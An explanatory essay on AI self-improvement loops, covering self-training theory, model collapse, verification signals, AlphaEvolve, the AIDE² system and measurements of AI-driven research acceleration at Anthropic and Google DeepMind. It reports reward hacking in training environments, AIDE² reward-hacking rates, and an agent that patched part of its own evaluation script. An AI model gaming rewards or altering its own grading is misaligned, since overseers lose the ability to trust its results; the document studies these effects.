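Their last experiment changed a fact and trained the models only on the new version. The models began to give the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new and the old. Such a model can't use its own checks to find out which of its beliefs are out of date.

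### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how training on self-judgement can work at all. In their theory, each response y to a question x gets a self-reward, a score the model can compute without help. The one they analyse is the log-probability of the whole response under the base model:

r_self(y | x) = log π_base(y | x)

The probability a model assigns to any given response is easy to compute. Finding the most probable response can be extremely hard, because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, and choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always lead to the most probable response. A model can therefore rarely produce the response it assigns the highest probability.

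Sharpening moves probability towards that favourite. In the simplest version, the model writes N responses to each question and learns to imitate the one with the highest self-reward. The developer runs the search once, during training, instead of every time someone asks a question. Once the favourite has more than half of the probability, choosing the most probable token at each step always produces it.

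The cost of getting there depends on how often the base model already produces its favourite, y*(x). Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C_cov = E_x [1 / π_base(y*(x) | x)]

If the base model's most likely response has a probability of 1% on every question, C_cov is 100, and 300 samples have a 95% chance of including that response. If the probability is one in a million, about three million samples are needed for the same chance. Huang and colleagues prove that for the hardest kinds of model, any method that only samples from the base model and reads probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to C_cov. A form of reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid this requirement in favourable cases, though its target is still the base model's most likely response.

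The correctness of the model's most probable response is a separate assumption that the mathematics doesn't prove, and the evidence for it is encouraging but limited. In tests of seven models on six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 responses often worked better than building one response by taking the most probable token at each step, and training preserved some of the benefit. But if the model's most probable response to the restaurant problem leaves out the appetizer, sharpening makes the model worse, just as the majority-vote theorem predicts for training on votes.

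In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025), Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues compare imitating successful solutions with learning from a verifier's verdicts through search or reinforcement learning. They prove that, with the same amount of data, learning from verdicts does better and that its lead widens as responses get longer. The proof assumes that the base model's correct solutions vary a lot and that some of its attempts score well above its average. Imitation does worse because the model has to learn the length and style of the solutions it copies, which don't affect the verdict. Both methods can use outside information, so the result doesn't prove that a model must fail when it trains on its own judgements.

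### What a closed loop can't add

The pessimistic argument begins with the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Let W be the facts about the world, M the model, and Y anything the model writes without consulting another source. Then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the restaurant raises the price of its appetizer to $12 after the model's training ends, no amount of sampling, voting or self-criticism will reveal the new price.

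Closed loops can also lose information. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare cases in their data and degenerate, an effect known as model collapse. Sampling alone can cause such losses. Suppose a model uses an unusual method in 1% of its responses, and each new model copies the exact proportions in 100 responses from the last one. There is a 37% chance that the method is absent from the first batch, and once it is absent it can't return. Its share stays at 1% on average, but in the long run it has a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of replacing all other methods. Larger batches slow this process but don't change the final odds.

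According to Chen and colleagues' survey, Zenil (2026) argues more broadly that if the share of outside information in training shrinks towards zero, variety declines and errors grow. On this view, a language model can't keep improving by self-training unless it keeps receiving new outside information or the system gains some way to build symbolic models of the world.

Results on model collapse depend heavily on whether the original data is kept. Yang and colleagues describe work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in which adding generated data to the original real data prevented collapse, while replacing the real data increased the error. But Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) found that even a small constant share of generated data eventually does harm. Both analyses concern simple regression models, so neither establishes what happens with language models. In a more realistic test, Nakamura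 and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained language models on their own text, and the models did not improve.

Self-improvement loops differ from these experiments because they select what they train on. A checker with an answer key accepts a correct solution however rare its method is, and each verdict can add at most one bit of information from outside the model. When the model selects by its own confidence or by agreement among its answers, the inequality still applies, and the model is most likely to discard correct answers when they are rare.

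### Making implied answers usable

The inequality doesn't measure how hard information is to use. The prices, the number of diners and the 20% tip determine the answer of $108, but a model that answers $96 hasn't worked it out. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet AlphaZero needed an enormous number of games to learn to play well.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, apply a measure of information that takes this into account. They consider an observer with a limited number of weights C and limited computation T, and look for the predictor P within those limits that describes the data X most briefly:

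P* = argmin_P { |P| + E[log 1/P(X)] }

The first term is the length of the predictor, and the second is how poorly it predicts the data. For the best predictor, the length |P*| measures how much structure the observer can learn, which is called epiplexity. The second term then measures how much of the data still looks random to that observer.

Suppose a model trains on a list of restaurant orders and has to predict the totals. If every total is $108, there is almost nothing to learn. If the totals are random, they are unpredictable, but there is still nothing to learn. If they follow from the orders, prices and tips, the model has to store a rule, which will also work on new bills. Totals that follow a complicated rule may look random to a small model, but a larger one may still be able to learn the rule.

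This measure can rise without new facts because some calculations are much easier in one direction than the other. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard. A proposer can therefore multiply two primes and give the solver a difficult problem whose answer the proposer already has. For functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, the difference in surprise between the two directions is provably at least c log n for inputs of n bits, where c is a constant. A solver can turn some of that difference into skill if the problem has structure it can learn, but otherwise the problem is only noise to it.

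Liu and colleagues conclude that a self-training loop keeps improving only if the proposer and the judge improve along with the solver, the model gains capacity as the material gets harder, and the system seeks out new information from outside. They reject the claim that self-training can't help at all, but agree with Zenil that a closed loop eventually stops improving. Their experiments cover only a coding task.

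Schaul is more optimistic in a position paper that Chen and colleagues also discuss, arguing that a closed system could master any skill if its feedback were informative and matched the goal, its experience were broad enough and its capacity were sufficient. For most tasks, the first condition isn't guaranteed without outside verification.

### One check in ten rounds

The Mirror Loop study, which Chen and colleagues describe, tested what happens when a model relies only on its own criticism. Models from three companies revised their answers for ten rounds on four kinds of task. With no outside feedback, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round was enough to make the answers start changing again.

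The measure tracks novelty, not accuracy, so less change between versions isn't necessarily a failure. A correct answer should stop changing. The models' weights also stayed fixed, so the experiment concerns revision and can't show that one check would fix a failing training loop. It does suggest that a small amount of checking can have a disproportionately large effect.

Chen and colleagues rank signals by reliability, from proof checkers down to a model's own confidence. Each step down the ranking is less reliable but covers a wider range of tasks. According to their survey, demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal is more reliable. Two of the survey's examples are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. These systems have produced new mathematical constructions and faster code for Google's computers.

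The survey calls this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". An obvious confounder is that the most reliable checks exist mainly for mathematics and code, which models have seen a great deal of in training and where progress is easy to demonstrate. A sound checker also doesn't guarantee that the loop will keep producing improvement, as the convoluted practice problems in the Lean self-play experiments showed. The survey also notes that the hierarchy ranks signals for a given goal and can't show whether that goal is still worth pursuing.

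### How little is enough?

Zenil's argument requires that the outside share of the training signal not shrink to zero, but Zenil doesn't say how large the share must be. Chen and colleagues call this number the "exchange rate" of grounding and report that nobody has established it.

The experiments in earlier sections measure outside help in units that can't be converted into one another, such as the share of faulty programs a gate lets through, how often a perfect check replaces a flawed one, and the number of true answers TraPO uses. J-Zero trains without human-written answers but starts with a ready-made judge. A common unit would therefore have to count what went into building a judge as well as each verdict it gives.

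The number of outside checks needed probably also depends on whether a model's mistakes have something in common, since Wilson and colleagues expect self-made labels to fail when many questions share an error, as with a widespread misconception. A model that gets a different item wrong in every restaurant bill might need very few outside checks. If it always leaves out the appetizer, its answers could be consistent across thousands of bills, and it would need at least one outside check of a bill that includes an appetizer.

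## How much outside verification do the AI laboratories' own improvement loops use?

The improvement loops that AI laboratories have described rely heavily on outside verification. AI now writes most of the code at some laboratories and runs many of the experiments, but the choice of which results to keep still depends largely on tests, timings, benchmarks and human judgment. It is less clear how much these loops speed up progress, because the laboratories measure different things and keep much of the evidence confidential.

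### Rewards for tasks that are hard to check

Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders see only what laboratories choose to publish, so the most advanced work is the hardest to study. Laboratories publish especially little about the rewards they use for hard-to-check tasks. When OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, its researcher Alexander Wei said that grading long proofs meant going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards, but the announcement didn't describe the reward. DeepSeek did publish its method for proofs, which trained a verifier on mathematicians' grades.

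According to Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report, the Chinese company's model Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own responses to open-ended requests against rubrics, and the results become rewards. Moonshot also keeps training the model as a judge on problems with checkable answers, so concrete rewards influence how it grades tasks that have none. This should help if skill at judging mathematics carries over to judging essays.

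Laboratories also buy training environments with explicit rewards. Each environment combines a simulated setting, such as a copy of an accounting program, with tasks for the model and a way to score the results. One environment might give the model a folder of receipts and check that it enters the restaurant bill as $108. For less clear-cut work, companies such as Mercor hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to write tasks and the criteria for success.

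TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (2025) describes growing demand for these environments. It cites a report in The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Although this was only a discussion, it suggests that laboratories valued explicit rewards highly while researchers were learning to train with weaker ones. An expert's criteria can still be flawed. Ross Taylor, a former Meta researcher, told TechCrunch that models are prone to reward hacking in these environments, and that even the best public environments usually need serious changes before they work.

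### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, is the clearest published case of AI output improving the infrastructure that AI runs on. Novikov and colleagues described it in a 2025 white paper. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that automatically runs and scores the program. AlphaEvolve puts earlier programs and their scores into a prompt, Gemini models propose changes, and the evaluator scores the new versions. AlphaEvolve saves promising versions in a database as starting points for later rounds.

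One task was to find a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's AI chips. The evaluator measured running time on the chips themselves. AlphaEvolve's solution made an operation used in training Gemini 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. For another task, the evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centres. The scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

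Gemini therefore helped reduce Gemini's training time, but only slightly. If each of ten successive generations cut training time by another 1%, the total saving would be just under 10%. The evaluator also stays fixed, so AlphaEvolve can only work on problems for which someone can write an evaluator.

### An agent that rewrites a research agent

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, is meant to improve the research process itself. Weco announced it on July 14, 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, a September paper by Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes the same system, with the same eight-day run length and seven accepted rewrites. Reward hacking fell from 63% to 34% according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026), but from 55% to 32% according to the paper.

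AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to improve a score, within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, including how it chooses which attempt to build on and what it puts in its prompts. The language models' weights never change. Claude Opus 4.7 powered the outer loop, and Gemini 3 Flash powered the research agents.

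Every version of the research agent works on the same tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent engineering. It sees one set of scores as it works, but its grade comes from hidden data:

g(a) = (1/T) Σ_t r_t(x̂_t)

Here x̂_t is the solution that agent a submits for task t, r_t is that solution's score on the hidden data, and T is the number of tasks. The outer loop accepts a rewrite only if its grade is higher than the best so far. Because the budget is fixed, a version can't get a higher grade by using more resources.

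In the main run, seven of 99 proposed rewrites passed, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two other runs, two and four rewrites passed. The final agent switches among five strategies, whereas the original always built on its best attempt so far. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 7 to 50 times shorter on the external benchmarks.

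Choosing the version with the highest of many noisy grades favours lucky versions, so better evidence comes from four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on all four. One was a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the selection tasks, although it was only a single task with three runs. On two of the four, an earlier version did better than the final one.

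The researchers measured reward hacking on separate chip-programming tasks by testing whether code that ran faster in isolation also sped up a real training program. The final agent's rate was 32%, compared with 39% for the human-engineered agent, but with 38 cases that is a difference of only about three cases. The final agent's code also includes a patch to part of its own evaluation, a scoring script that crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed. The repair was sensible, but it shows that the agent could change part of its own grading.

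A better research agent isn't necessarily better at improving research agents. Throughout the main run, the human-engineered agent did the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues then gave that job to the version from step 47, in three runs of 50 steps. The final grade averaged 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-engineered agent did the rewriting. The runs with the step-47 version neared their final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but results varied so much between runs that the researchers call the test inconclusive. AIDE² improved against a fixed outside test, but it is still unknown whether such improvements compound.

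### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions behind this estimate. These figures don't show who decided what the code should do.

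Anthropic also polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview increased their output about fourfold. Such estimates are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and criticised its sample size, wording and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

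Tests of the models themselves are more informative, though they differ in who or what judges the result.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | How Anthropic judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) | Correctness checks and a timer |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (about November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | A Claude model |
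| Suggesting a better next step than a researcher who took a detour | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | A Claude model that could see how the session turned out |

The speed test has a concrete reward. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. The result depends on how inefficient the original code is, so it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster. The other two tests rely on a judge from the same family as the models it grades. For the last test, the researchers chose moments when the person had made a poor decision. In 127 other cases, where the person's next step was already strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20% of the time.

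In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

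### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the combined effect of such gains. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but the company let them use its models for free.

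They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an index of combined benchmark scores, which has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Models already score near the maximum on these benchmarks, and nobody knows how closely the scores reflect performance on harder, less clearly defined work.

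METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the redactions include the reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

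In a public document in August, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of less than 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2x, and that METR calculated 1.97x from one of its indicators.

Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done. A model's capabilities depend on the compute used to train it and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress, so Cotra estimates that they must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

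rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra puts the current figure nearer 10, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12, which is consistent with that, but they are again estimating their own productivity.

A large speed-up doesn't require AI to work without people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

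### Google DeepMind's two statements

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capabilities index had risen steadily. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment.

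On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps researchers design networks, tune settings, generate training data and fix bugs. People oversee the process, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents also control part of the compute used to develop new Gemini models.

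Both statements could be true. If each gain takes more work than the last, a laboratory may need ever more help from AI to keep a steady pace, and its index would show no acceleration. The November statement is an executive's judgement, so it doesn't overturn the October one, which rests on an index and a count of code changes.

Google's 88% is also compatible with Anthropic's 80%, because Google counted changes that needed a person's involvement, while Anthropic counted lines that Claude wrote. If an engineer asks Claude for a change and guides the work, the result could count towards both.

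### Who writes the tests

People wrote the evaluators for AlphaEvolve, the selection rule for AIDE² and the rubric for Anthropic's supervision experiment. Current models are still weak at this kind of work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) asked models to design new AI evaluations for their November update. METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however, and the newest reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

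As AI produces more work, laboratories also have a reason to let it do more of the checking. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Human engineers had written that code, so the test doesn't show how well Claude catches the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself.
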